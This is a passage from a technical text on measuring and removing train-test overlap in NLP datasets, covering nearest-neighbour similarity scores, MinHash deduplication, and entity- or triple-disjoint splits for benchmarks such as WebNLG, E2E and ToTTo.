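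Copying the best-scoring answer among those to the seven nearest training questions would have scored 28.5, more than any model. The system was supposed to draw on Wikipedia passages, but replacing them with random passages only lowered its score from 24.42 to 24.20. Krishna and colleagues suspect that overlap with the training set was one reason the replacement made so little difference.

### Nearest neighbours

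Comparing strings is the most common way to measure overlap, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), and having people read pairs is expensive. A cheaper way to catch reworded material is to give every test item a similarity score with its closest training item:

$$s(x) = \max_{t \in \text{train}} \cos\big(v(x), v(t)\big).$$

Here $v$ turns a text into a vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging $s(x)$ over the test set gives a figure for the whole dataset.

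Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, used a simple $v$ that counts the words in a text, leaving out common ones. They applied it to AIMed, a dataset for detecting interactions between proteins, in which many items come from the same document. With a random split, the average similarity was 97 out of 100. When they kept all the items from each document on the same side of the split, the similarity fell to 67, and the scores of three models fell by 13 to 14 points. BioBERT, the best of them, fell from 77.9 to 64.4.

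Counting shared words can match texts with opposite meanings. The film reviews "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" get a perfect score of 100, because the filter for common words removes everything else, including "not". Embeddings can capture meaning better. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) used them on eleven datasets in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, averaging each test item's similarity with its five nearest training items.

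The resulting numbers have no absolute scale, because they depend on the embedding and the size of the training set. For WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the average similarity was 0.594 with a general-purpose embedding and 0.878 with one from a model trained on the task. The average also rises with more training data, since a larger set is more likely to contain something close to a given test item. On the news dataset AG News, it rose from 0.546 with 1,000 training items to 0.751 with all of them.

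Copying from the nearest neighbour avoids this problem, because the result is on the same scale as a model's score. Kambhatla and colleagues gave each AG News article the topic of its nearest training article and were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a trained model and 25.7% for guessing. On WinoGrande, copying was right 51.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. They studied only classification and extracting answers from passages, but the test also works for generation if the text paired with the nearest training input is used as the output and scored like any other system's.

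They also suggest scoring the items where copying fails separately. On AG News, a trained model got 69.5% of these right, compared with 98.4% where copying succeeds. But when they read 100 such failures from five datasets, most had an ambiguous or wrong label on the test item or its neighbour, so a low score on these items partly reflects bad labels.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn similarity into a yes or no. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) averaged the similarity of the questions and the similarity of the answers, on a scale up to 100. They read the most similar pairs at several possible thresholds and chose 60, because below it they found no test question that a model could have answered by remembering the training question it was paired with. In one pair, which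 scored 95, one question asks for "a tool for indicating air pressure" and the other for the weather instrument that measures air pressure, and the answer to both is a barometer. A search for long runs of identical words would miss this pair, because the only run the questions share is "air pressure".

The threshold excluded most of the questions from DROP, a dataset that requires simple reasoning with numbers. Only 867 of 3,277 fell below 60, and 652 remained after Hartill and colleagues also removed those whose answer shared a word with the nearest neighbour's answer. They trained one model with extra data designed to teach numerical reasoning and another without it, then scored both on the same 652 questions to avoid comparing an easy slice with a hard one. The extra data raised the score from 41.7 to 45.5, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

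Exact matching is sometimes enough to measure overlap. When Zhang, Li and colleagues also counted re-saved photographs and slightly altered captions as matches, their overlap rates rose by less than one percentage point. The rating collections had reused the same images and captions, whereas in ELI5 and Natural Questions different people had asked the same thing in their own words.

### When shared material goes unused

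An overlap rate measures how much a model could have recited. In one dataset that Elangovan and colleagues studied, the task was to find gene names in sentences. The model scored 87.1 on test sentences whose similarity to the training set was between 50 and 75, but only 78.5 on those above 75, most of which matched a training sentence perfectly. The higher group had only 47 sentences, and six with exact copies in the training set accounted for much of the drop. The model had not learned the right answers for those copies even during training.

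Larger amounts of duplication can also be harmless. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) found that a dataset for telling human from machine writing stored each human-written abstract about five times, so a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping all copies of an abstract in the same set changed scores by only about 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, sometimes up and sometimes down. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a spoken-language model, reports that 60 of the 300 prompts in one test set also occurred in the training data. Removing the exact matches from the test sets changed the scores, but every model kept its overall rank.

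A slice can also be too small to show how much the overlap changed the result. In the program-generation benchmark of *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026), 8.5% of a 400-item test split copied a training item verbatim, and another 74.5% were variants of one. Judging by comparisons across the overlap slices, the overlap may have raised the main result by up to about twelve points or lowered it by up to ten.

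An overlap rate counts only the matches that the method can find, so a low rate doesn't show that the test set is clean. *A Model Can Help Itself* therefore calls the remaining items "unflagged" instead of clean. For pretrained models, the count also has to include overlap with the pretraining data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) measured this for 83 software engineering benchmarks and found an average overlap of 4.8% for those in Python, though some had much more and the code-generation problems of LiveCodeBench had none.

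One can test whether a model used the shared material by retraining it without that material. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this with Pearl and DENEB, two programs that score image captions. Pearl is trained on Spica's training set, and DENEB on that of a third collection, Nebula, which contains 50.2% of the ratings in the Polaris test set. Both programs had therefore been trained on many of the test ratings.

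When Pearl was trained without the duplicates, its score on the Polaris test set fell from 61.3 to 57.6 (the score is a rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100). The drop could have happened because Pearl had less data to learn from. The version trained on everything scored 6.4 points higher than the other version on duplicated test items, but also 1.2 points higher on items whose images neither version had seen. Subtracting the second gain from the first, to account for the extra training data, gives an estimate of 5.2 points for what the duplicates themselves contributed. For DENEB, the same calculation gave 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

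Repetition is part of the explanation. Spica stores a duplicated pair once per rating, 6.4 times on average, while Nebula stores it once. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the same small neural network on each collection, having seen the duplicates raised its score by 8.4 points with Spica and 3.2 with Nebula. The kind of model matters too, since a simple linear model gained only about 2 points from either collection. Pearl's advantage on the duplicated items also grew with every pass over the training data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4 after the last, while the overlap rate stayed at 68.4%.

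## Finding and removing duplicates

Once an audit has found copies, the dataset's creator can delete them or keep them all on the same side of the split. The usual procedure is to search first for exact copies, then for long passages that appear in more than one text, and finally for near-duplicates, which differ from another item only slightly in wording or format.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

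To find exact copies, a program normalises each item, turns it into a hash (a short number computed from the text) and looks for hashes that occur more than once. Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, found 1,430 identical pairs of input and text in E2E and deleted them. E2E is a dataset of about 51,000 restaurant recommendations, which crowdworkers wrote from inputs listing three to eight attributes, such as the restaurant's name, food and price range. Its creators had put all copies of the same input in the same set, so the duplicates gave some examples extra weight but didn't put test pairs in the training set.

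Exact matching misses duplicates that differ by even one character. In LM1B, a benchmark made of sentences from the news, two copies of a sentence about Cleveland differ by a comma. Removing punctuation would fix that case, but it wouldn't help with a report that begins "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one copy and "(AP)" in the other. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) give both examples in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, and therefore also searched for long shared passages.

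One method finds repeated passages by joining all the texts into one sequence and sorting its suffixes. A suffix is everything from some position to the end, so the suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Suffixes that start with the same passage end up side by side, so the program only has to compare neighbours. In this list, the neighbours "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, which is the longest repeat in the word. For C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web text for training language models, sorting took under 12 hours on one large machine, and removing the repeats took less than an hour more.

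When two texts shared a passage of at least 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Lee and colleagues removed it from one of them. Repeats of under 10 tokens were common in ordinary text. A manual check found no false matches at 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. But 90% of the texts in LM1B are shorter than 50 tokens, so the search could not find identical copies among them. It would also miss the 13-word reference about Alan Shepard's birthplace and occupation.

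### Near-duplicates

A text with a changed word every few lines may have no long passage in common with the original. The standard remedy is to cut each text into overlapping runs of $k$ words, called shingles, and compare the sets. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

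Suppose two texts differ by one word: "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire and served as a test pilot" and the same sentence with "York" in place of "Hampshire". With $k=2$, each version has 12 shingles and they share 10, so the similarity is 10/14, or 0.71. With $k=5$, each has 9 and they share 4, so the similarity is 4/14, or 0.29. In a 500-word text, changing one word leaves a similarity of about 0.98 with $k=5$. Five-word shingles are common for web pages but too long for datasets in which most texts are one sentence.

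Leskovec (2024) estimates in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, how long it would take to compare every pair of documents. A million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days at a million comparisons per second. Ten million documents would take over a year.

MinHash makes each comparison cheaper. Imagine all possible shingles in a random order, and let $h(A)$ be the first shingle in that order that belongs to $A$. Then

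$$\Pr[h(A) = h(B)] = J(A,B).$$

To see why, take the first shingle in the order that belongs to either text. It is equally likely to be any member of $A \cup B$. If both texts contain it, then it is the first shingle of both, and $h(A)$ equals $h(B)$. If only one text contains it, the two values differ. The probability of agreement is therefore the share of the union that the two texts have in common. A hundred random orders give each text a signature of a hundred values, and the share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of their similarity. For a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04. (In practice, a hash function stands in for each random order.)

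That still leaves 500 billion pairs of signatures. Banding avoids most of them by cutting each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values and comparing two texts only if they agree on every value in at least one band. A program can find these candidates by sorting texts into buckets, without going through the pairs. For two texts with similarity $s$, the probability of becoming candidates is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

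With 20 bands of 5 values, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 agrees on any one band with probability $0.8^5 = 0.328$. It fails on all 20 with probability $0.672^{20} = 0.00035$, so the method catches it with probability 0.9996. A pair with a similarity of 0.4 agrees on a given band with probability 0.010 and becomes a candidate with probability 0.19. Other settings move the cut-off:

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 | 450 bands of 20 |
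|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 | 0.995 |

Ten bands of 10 use the same hundred values as 20 bands of 5 but miss about a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8. Lee and colleagues used the setting in the last column, which has a much sharper cut-off but needs 9,000 values per text.

The program compares every candidate pair in full, so a false candidate only adds computing time, but a duplicate pair missed by the search stays in the data. Lee and colleagues counted two texts as duplicates if their actual Jaccard similarity and their edit similarity were both above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-token changes needed to turn one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text.

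Raising the final threshold misses more copies, and lowering it deletes more texts that merely look alike. One pair that Lee and colleagues found right at 0.8 consists of two web pages that sell parking near different restaurants in almost the same words. A language model learns little from the second page. In data-to-text generation, though, the texts that put Shepard's birth in New Hampshire and in New York would belong to different inputs, and a model has to read the input to get each right. It is therefore safer to compare inputs as well as texts, and to read some pairs from just above and below the threshold before deleting anything.

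### Grouping before splitting

If a dataset has no split yet, its creator can keep copies of training items out of the test set without deleting anything. They can group all the copies of each item and assign whole groups to the training, development and test sets. Running a duplicate filter on each set separately after the split would miss every pair of copies that had landed in different sets. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) also recommends deduplicating before the split for this reason.

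Lee and colleagues linked every matching pair of documents and grouped all documents connected by these links. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same group, even if the similarity between A and C is below the threshold. Most groups in C4 were single pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. A group that large would dominate a test set, so it has to be trimmed or put in the training set.

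Texts sometimes need to be grouped by where they came from, which similarity of wording can't reveal. RotoWire pairs statistics from professional basketball games with journalists' summaries. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada (2020), in *SportSett:Basketball*, found that some games in RotoWire-FG, an expanded version, appeared in more than one set, each time with a different summary. The original RotoWire had almost the same amount of repetition. Two journalists may describe a game in quite different words, so a filter that compares summaries could easily miss the repeat even though the statistics are identical.

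The remedy was to put each game and all its summaries in a single set. Thomson and colleagues also put each season in a single set, because summaries often quote a player's averages over several games. GEM, a shared collection of generation benchmarks, has a copy of their data called *sportsett_basketball*, in which each game is one record with a list of summaries. RotoWire's creators have recommended the new dataset since September 2020, according to a copy of their notes on Ecosyste.ms. *BasketTactics* (2026) also groups its data by game. It has nearly 40,000 question-answer pairs from only 45 games, so a random split would have put questions about practically every game in all three sets.

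Thomson and colleagues trained ten models on the contaminated split and ten on a version without the repeats, and found no significant difference in BLEU. They point out that a model trained on one journalist's account of a game was scored against a different journalist's account. The result is therefore weak evidence that the repeats were harmless, because a model might have memorised which players to mention with little effect on its BLEU score.

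Grouping puts all the references for one input in the same set, and those that differ should all be kept. They express the same content in different ways, which is useful in training and makes scoring fairer. E2E has 8.1 references per input on average, so keeping only one would discard seven texts in eight. Only a repeat of both input and text is redundant, and removing such a repeat from the test references doesn't change BLEU.

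### Deleting from training or from test

Regrouping the data would prevent comparison with scores already published on the original split. Deleting the copies from the training set leaves the test set unchanged, but it removes some training data and requires retraining the model. If retraining isn't possible, the only option is to delete the copies from the test set. This makes the test set smaller and changes its mix of items, since common kinds of text are more likely to have copies.

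Lee and colleagues kept the test copy and deleted the training copy. Developers of language models often do the same with benchmarks. For *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a family of small models, the developers deleted every training document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark item. This removed 2.3 million documents but only 0.4% of the text.

The check has to come after any other corrections to the data, as the cleaned version of E2E illustrates. Crowdworkers had often left out an attribute or written a wrong one. One input describes Cotto as a coffee shop by the river with a price range of less than £20, but one of its texts puts Cotto in the city centre and doesn't mention the price. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used a program to rewrite the inputs to match the texts. The number of distinct inputs in the training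 set rose from 4,862 to 8,362, even though the set lost many of its texts.

Correcting the inputs could make a training input identical to a test input, which the original split had prevented. Dušek and colleagues removed the items that overlapped with the test set, which amounted to 20% of the training texts and about 8% of the development texts. They kept all 4,693 test texts.

TGen, one of the neural systems tested, did better with the smaller, cleaner training set. On the cleaned test set, its BLEU score rose from 39.2 to 40.7, and its rate of missing, added or wrong attributes fell from 4.05% to 0.87%. The original training data, which gave the score of 39.2, had given 66.4 on the original test set. The cleaned test set has more varied inputs and only about 3.5 references for each, compared with 7.4 before, and having fewer references lowers BLEU, so the difference between 66.4 and 39.2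 is not a measure of memorisation.

### Duplicates in web text

Lee and colleagues applied both of their methods to four datasets that researchers used to train and test language models.

| Dataset | Validation texts with a near-duplicate in training | Validation tokens inside a 50-token passage from training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 14.35% | 3.37% |
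| LM1B (news sentences) | 4.92% | 0.02% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.72% | 0.67% |

C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for duplicates, C4 by hashing each paragraph and RealNews by hashing the first 100 characters of each article. One 61-word advertising sentence still occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set.

The copies distorted scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.8 on the official validation set. Its perplexity was 10.1 on sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on the rest.

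Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After two passes over the data, such tokens made up 1.57% of the output for the original, 0.26% after near-duplicate removal and 0.17% after passage removal. After one pass, both methods reduced the share at least tenfold. This measure counts only verbatim recall, so a passage with one altered word in the middle could go unnoticed.

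Later work found limits to deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same three models and found that deduplication reduced memorisation of texts that appeared up to about 100 times in the original C4. It did not help with texts repeated more often, probably because the filters had missed some of the copies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two series of models, one trained with deduplication and one without, and found only a slight benefit. The models trained on deduplicated data had made one and a half passes over it, which may have offset some of the gain.

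Altered copies are part of the explanation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined repeated passages in the Pile, a large training corpus. A tenth of those that occurred 32 times had more than 32 further copies with small changes. An altered copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, according to the summary of that research in *Merlin* (2026). *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that some memorisation also occurs with little or no duplication.

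In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on a further deduplicated C4 predicted ordinary C4 validation text slightly worse than models trained on ordinary C4, although Lee and colleagues had seen no disadvantage in deduplication. That validation text includes copies of training text, and Lee and colleagues had found that models trained on deduplicated data do worse on such copies. At least part of the drop in performance may therefore come from reduced memorisation, for which the original models should not have received credit.

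Deduplication is now routine, and the settings have changed little. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses MinHash with five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.8. On a set of chat logs with many repeats, the number of copies of a text was a better predictor of memorisation than the model's existing ability to predict that text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that current web corpora still contain near-duplicates, reworded templates and pages with the same content in other words, even after aggressive filtering.

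### Distinct inputs, shared facts

WebSplit had no duplicated inputs, but models could still score well on it by reciting memorised facts, so even a perfect duplicate filter would not have prevented the problem. Shimorina and Gardent saw the same risk in data-to-text generation.

The two seven-triple inputs about Alan Shepard in WebNLG that differ in one triple share six of their eight distinct triples, a similarity of 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep both. Two seven-triple inputs that share only his birthplace have a similarity of 1/13, or 0.08, yet training on one exposes a model to the birthplace it must state for the other. To catch that pair, a filter would have to count any shared triple as a match. Grouping all inputs linked by such matches could then put most of what WebNLG contains about Shepard into a single group.

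## Keeping facts, entities or topics apart

Treating two inputs as a match when they share a single triple controls which facts the test set can share with the training set, as well as removing duplicates. The same procedure works for entities and topics. A program lists the facts, entities or topics in each input, links any two inputs that share one, and groups linked inputs as it would group duplicates. The dataset's creator then assigns whole groups to the training, development and test sets, starting with the largest group, until the proportions are roughly right.

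The program can go through the inputs once, record the group in which each unit last appeared, and merge two groups whenever an input contains units from both. This avoids comparing every pair of inputs.

### Six inputs

A corpus of six inputs is enough to show how much depends on the choice of unit.

| Input | Triples |
|---|---|
| A | (Shepard, birthPlace, New Hampshire) |
| B | (Shepard, birthPlace, New Hampshire), (Shepard, occupation, test pilot) |
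| C | (Aldrin, occupation, fighter pilot) |
| D | (Aldrin, nationality, United States) |
| E | (Shepard, nationality, United States) |
| F | (Ajax, ground, De Toekomst) |

| Split | What no two sets may share | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-disjoint | A complete input | A / B / C / D / E / F | 6 |
| Triple-disjoint | A triple | AB / C / D / E / F | 5 |
| Subject-disjoint | A subject | ABE / CD / F | 3 |
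| Entity-disjoint | A subject or object | ABCDE / F | 2 |

With an input-disjoint split, A could be in the training set and B in the test set, so the model would already have been trained on half of what it has to write. A triple-disjoint split keeps A and B together because both contain the triple for Shepard's birthplace. A subject-disjoint split keeps all the inputs about Shepard together, and does the same for Aldrin. An entity-disjoint split also groups inputs that share an object. Since D and E both mention the United States, all five inputs about the two astronauts end up in one group.

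Two groups are too few to fill separate training, development and test sets. Even without a development set, a model trained on the astronauts would be tested on a football club, with a relation it had never seen. In this corpus, new entities are only available together with a new topic and a new relation. A category split, which holds out whole topics, would produce the same two groups here. In a larger dataset, it would usually be less strict than an entity-disjoint split, because different topics can share entities, such as a country linked to both astronauts and politicians.

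Grouping by triple also doesn't guarantee that the training set covers the relations in the test set. If D is in the training set and E is in the test set, the model has an example of how English expresses a nationality, but if F is in the test set, it has no example of the relation "ground". This is why Aharoni and Goldberg needed a separate rule about relations for WebSplit. A creator who wants new relations in the test set can group by relation instead, which gives the groups ABC, DE and F.

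### One country, one group

Shepard and Aldrin are in the same group only because the United States links them. In a real dataset, it would also link them to American airports, universities and monuments, and to everything linked to those. Most of the data could end up in one group too large for the test set, leaving only a few odd topics to test on.

The simplest remedy is to count only subjects, or to ignore any entity that occurs in more than a certain number of inputs. The United States can then appear in every set, while Shepard is still confined to one. This is often what the dataset's creator wanted, since there is little need to test a model on countries missing from its training data.

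Another remedy is to delete the inputs that cause the links. Without D, the six-input corpus falls into three groups: ABE, C and F. Levy, Remus and colleagues did this in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015) with pairs of words such as "cat" and "animal", where a classifier had to decide whether the first word implied the second. They divided the vocabulary at random into training words and test words, then discarded every pair that had one of each, which removed about half of each dataset.

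If a share $p$ of the words goes to training and the two words of a pair are independent, a share $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs has one word on each side and is lost. That is half the pairs when $p = 0.5$. Text generation would lose far more of its data, because its inputs contain more entities. An input with seven triples about one subject can have eight entities. If 80% of entities go to training at random, only $0.8^8$, or 17%, of such inputs have all their entities in training, and about one in 390,000 has all of them on the test side.

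Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, lost much less data on a similar task, with pairs like "Mumbai" and "city". They split the test set into 83 small folds and, for each fold, removed only the training pairs that shared a name or a category with it, which left 90% of the training data on average. However, each fold needs its own trained model, which is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a text generator.

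Dataset creators who can afford new annotation can keep the training set unchanged and collect new test inputs about entities that don't appear in it, or invent the entities.

### New facts about familiar names

Shimorina and Gardent made a triple-disjoint split of WebNLG, in which a test triple may share one or two of its three parts with a training triple, but not all three. If the test set contains (Alan Shepard, deathPlace, California), the training set may contain Shepard's birthplace, another person who died in California, or a different relation between Shepard and California. The split keeps all 16,095 inputs of the version they used and divides them in almost the same proportions as the original split.

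They compared two ways of handling names: a copy mechanism combined with a component meant to prevent repetition, and delexicalisation, which replaces names and values with placeholders before training. The usual method for WebNLG replaces a subject with its category and an object with its relation. Pasricha, Arcan and Buitelaar (2020), in *Utilising Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Data-to-Text Generation*, give the example "200 Public Square has 45 floors and is located in Cleveland, United States", which becomes "BUILDING has FLOORCOUNT floors and is located in LOCATION, COUNTRY". The model learns to write sentences of the second kind, and a program then fills in the values from the input. Because the model never sees the building's name, it can't learn how many floors that building has.

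Delexicalisation only works if the program can find the names it has to replace in the training texts. An input might say "Barack Obama" where the text says "the former President of the United States". Gardent and colleagues describe an input that lists "Noodle" as an ingredient of the Indonesian dish bakso, while the text says "noodles", so exact matching leaves the word in place. Training on that pair teaches the model to write "noodles" for whatever ingredient a food has. In the data for their 2017 competition, delexicalisation cut the input vocabulary from 2,703 words to 1,300, but the output vocabulary only from 5,374 to 5,013, which suggests that many names stayed in the texts.

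Shimorina and Gardent trained four encoder-decoders: a plain one, one with copying, one with delexicalisation and one with both. A judge read the outputs for 44 inputs in both test sets and marked whether each subject, relation and object was expressed correctly.

| Model | BLEU, original split | BLEU, triple-disjoint split | Parts right, original split | Parts right, triple-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
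| Plain | 54 | 9 | 69% | 10% |
| Copying | 61 | 34 | 83% | 41% |
| Delexicalisation | 56 | 44 | 84% | 70% |
| Both | 56 | 48 | 87% | 77% |

A researcher who relied on BLEU would have chosen copying alone on the original split, though it was 14 points worse than the combination when the facts were new. The judge's marks come from one person and few inputs, but they are the better evidence because the inputs were the same for both splits. The plain model's drop from 69% to 10% was therefore due to the change in training data, not to harder test items.

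One input gave the number of floors and the completion date of 108 St Georges Terrace, an office building. The plain model trained on the original split left out both and wrote that the building had cost 120 million Australian dollars, a fact it seems to have memorised with the building's name. The plain model trained on the new split wrote that the coach of the Democratic Party in the United States was the British Conservative Party. Both models with delexicalisation got the sentence right on both splits.

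The plain model's collapse was partly due to trouble with unfamiliar names, so it does not measure memorised facts alone. Delexicalisation removes most of that trouble, but the delexicalised model still lost 12 BLEU points, and its share of correct parts fell by 14 percentage points. Names that the matching missed may explain some of this remaining loss.

Shimorina and Gardent noticed that copying, though designed for unfamiliar words, worked better for names the model had seen in training. The model often replaced new names with common ones. For example, it replaced Cocum, the name of a coffee shop, with Fitzbillies, which occurs in 2,371 training examples. On WebNLG's new split, half of the copying model's outputs that the judge read also contained repetitions, such as one that gave 1001 kelvins an escape velocity of 1001 kelvins.

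Cocum and Fitzbillies come from E2E, a dataset of restaurant recommendations. Shimorina and Gardent also made a stricter split of E2E. Most of its attributes have fewer than eight possible values, so keeping those values apart was impractical, and they instead reserved four of the 34 restaurant names for the test set. On the stricter split, BLEU fell from 56 to 52 for the plain model and from 68 to 57 for the model with copying. It rose from 67 to 72 with delexicalisation and from 68 to 72 with both copying and delexicalisation.

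The change was small because E2E has few facts worth memorising. Its inputs are made-up combinations, so the same restaurant has a low customer rating in one and a high rating in another, and a model that tied a rating to a name would often be wrong. The new split wasn't stricter for the delexicalised models, because they never saw the names it kept apart. Copying lost the most because it had to produce those names. A stricter split can therefore leave scores almost unchanged either because the model generalises well or because the split separates something the model doesn't rely on.

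### New astronauts, new topics

In the 2017 WebNLG competition, delexicalisation alone did not prevent large drops in score on new categories. The organisers' baseline used it and fell from 52.4 BLEU on familiar categories to 6.1 on new ones. It named each object's placeholder after the relation, so a new relation produced a placeholder that was not in the training data. The University of Melbourne's system used general entity identifiers as placeholders, adding the entity's type where DBpedia had one. Its score fell from 54.5 to 33.3, but 33.3 was still the best score on new categories for any learned system. The systems differed in other ways, but placeholders that recur across topics probably helped.

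Pasricha and colleagues trained the same network with and without delexicalisation. Delexicalisation raised BLEU from 4.3 to 15.2 on new categories and lowered it from 53.8 to 52.4 on familiar ones. On new categories, it also raised the share of output entities that were correct from 38% to 86%, but the outputs still mentioned only 15.5% of the entities in the input, up from 7%.

In these tests, the topics, entities and most relations were all new at once. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task Overview and Evaluation Results* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) describes the next competition, which added test inputs with familiar categories but new entities, such as the Chinese astronaut Nie Haisheng. The organisers moved the five previously new categories into the training set, added a sixth, and had people write texts for a new test set. It contained 490 inputs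 with familiar categories and entities, 393 with new entities only, and 896 from three new categories: films, scientists and musical works. Human raters scored how correctly the texts stated the subjects and objects, from 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU: familiar | New entities | New categories | Correctness: familiar | New entities | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI (Shanghai) | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 |
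| NILC | 56.2 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 93.1 | 78.3 | 65.9 |
| FORGe (rules) | 43.0 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Human references | – | – | – | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.2 |

On familiar material, the raters found almost no difference between the three systems and the human references. But the correctness of NILC, a University of São Paulo system that fine-tuned the pretrained model BART, fell by 15 points when only the entities were new and was another 12 points lower for new categories. Both kinds of novelty therefore seem to have hurt it, which a benchmark containing only familiar material would not have shown.

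Amazon's system lost 11 BLEU points between familiar and new categories but less than one point of correctness. This may be partly because the references for the new material are harder to match. FORGe, the rule-based baseline, lost 5 BLEU points although it had learned nothing from the training set. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers wrote only basic templates for relations missing from the training data. The raters saw only 54, 37 and 87 inputs from the three slices, so differences of a point or two in their ratings mean little.

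Test inputs with new entities usually differ from the training data in other ways too. According to GEM, the shared collection of generation benchmarks, 1,295 of this test set's 1,410 inputs with more than one triple combine relations in a way that no training input does. GEM also sorts the inputs by whether their subjects and objects occur in training, but it counts an input's objects as unseen only if all of them are new. An input with six new objects and one old one therefore counts as seen. An author who reports such a slice should state which rule produced it.

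A yes-or-no slice also can't show how performance changes as more of the input becomes unfamiliar. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph-to-text Generation Models*, built benchmarks to measure this. They started from KELM, a large collection that pairs facts from the Wikidata database with model-written sentences, and had crowdworkers reject pairs whose text didn't match the facts. One benchmark has 2,126 inputs with familiar relations and some new entities. The other has 1,311 inputs with both new entities and new relations, grouped into five bands by the share of these elements that are new, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

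English models trained on WebNLG scored between 5 and 20 BLEU points lower on these benchmarks than on WebNLG's own test set. The benchmarks also differed from WebNLG in the source of their facts and the style of their texts, so not all of this loss is due to new entities and relations. The models sometimes used a phrase from the wrong topic, such as writing that a building "was born on" a date. These errors were more common when both the entities and the relations were new.

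Scores mostly fell as the share of new elements rose, but jumped back up in the 90–100% band. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent think this is probably because 48% of the inputs in that band have only one triple, which makes them easier to write about. Input size also interferes with comparisons between the two benchmarks. The more triples an input has, the less likely it is that all its relations are familiar, so 90% of the inputs with familiar relations have a single triple, compared with 13% of those with new relations. Plotting scores against novelty would be fairer with inputs of the same size.

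The smaller of two related models did better when fewer elements were new, and the larger one did better when more than 70% were new. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent suggest that the smaller model relied more on memorised elements. This explanation fits the results, but nobody checked it by looking for text recited from the training data.

### Tables with unfamiliar headers

WebNLG's inputs have labelled categories, but *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of tables from all over Wikipedia, needed a substitute for them. Its task is to write one sentence about a few highlighted cells in a table. One table lists the competitions of the German sprinter Gabriele Becker under headers such as "Year", "Venue" and "Event". Many athletes have tables like it, so a random split would put similar tables in every set.

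Parikh and colleagues used the set of header values as a rough label for the kind of table. Let $h(d)$ be the headers of example $d$. They kept a training example only if it met at least one of two conditions:

$$D_{\text{train}} = \{d \in D_{\text{orig}} : h(d) \notin h(D_{\text{dev}}) \cup h(D_{\text{test}}) \ \text{ or } \ \text{count}(h(d), D_{\text{orig}}) > 5\}.$$

If a set of headers occurs in the test set and in three training examples, all three are removed from the training set. If it occurs in 400 training examples, they all stay, and the test example goes into the overlap slice. This removed 8.4% of the training examples and left 120,761. The limit of 5 was chosen because it splits the test set almost evenly, into 3,853 examples whose headers occur in training and 3,847 whose headers don't. The corresponding counts for the development set are 3,784 and 3,916.

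ToTTo's sentences come from Wikipedia, and the best model not pretrained on it scored 52.7 BLEU on the overlap slice and 34.8 on the other. Human raters found a much smaller difference in faithfulness. They judged 78.7% of outputs on the overlap slice and 74.2% on the other to be faithful, meaning that the table or a reference supported everything in the output.

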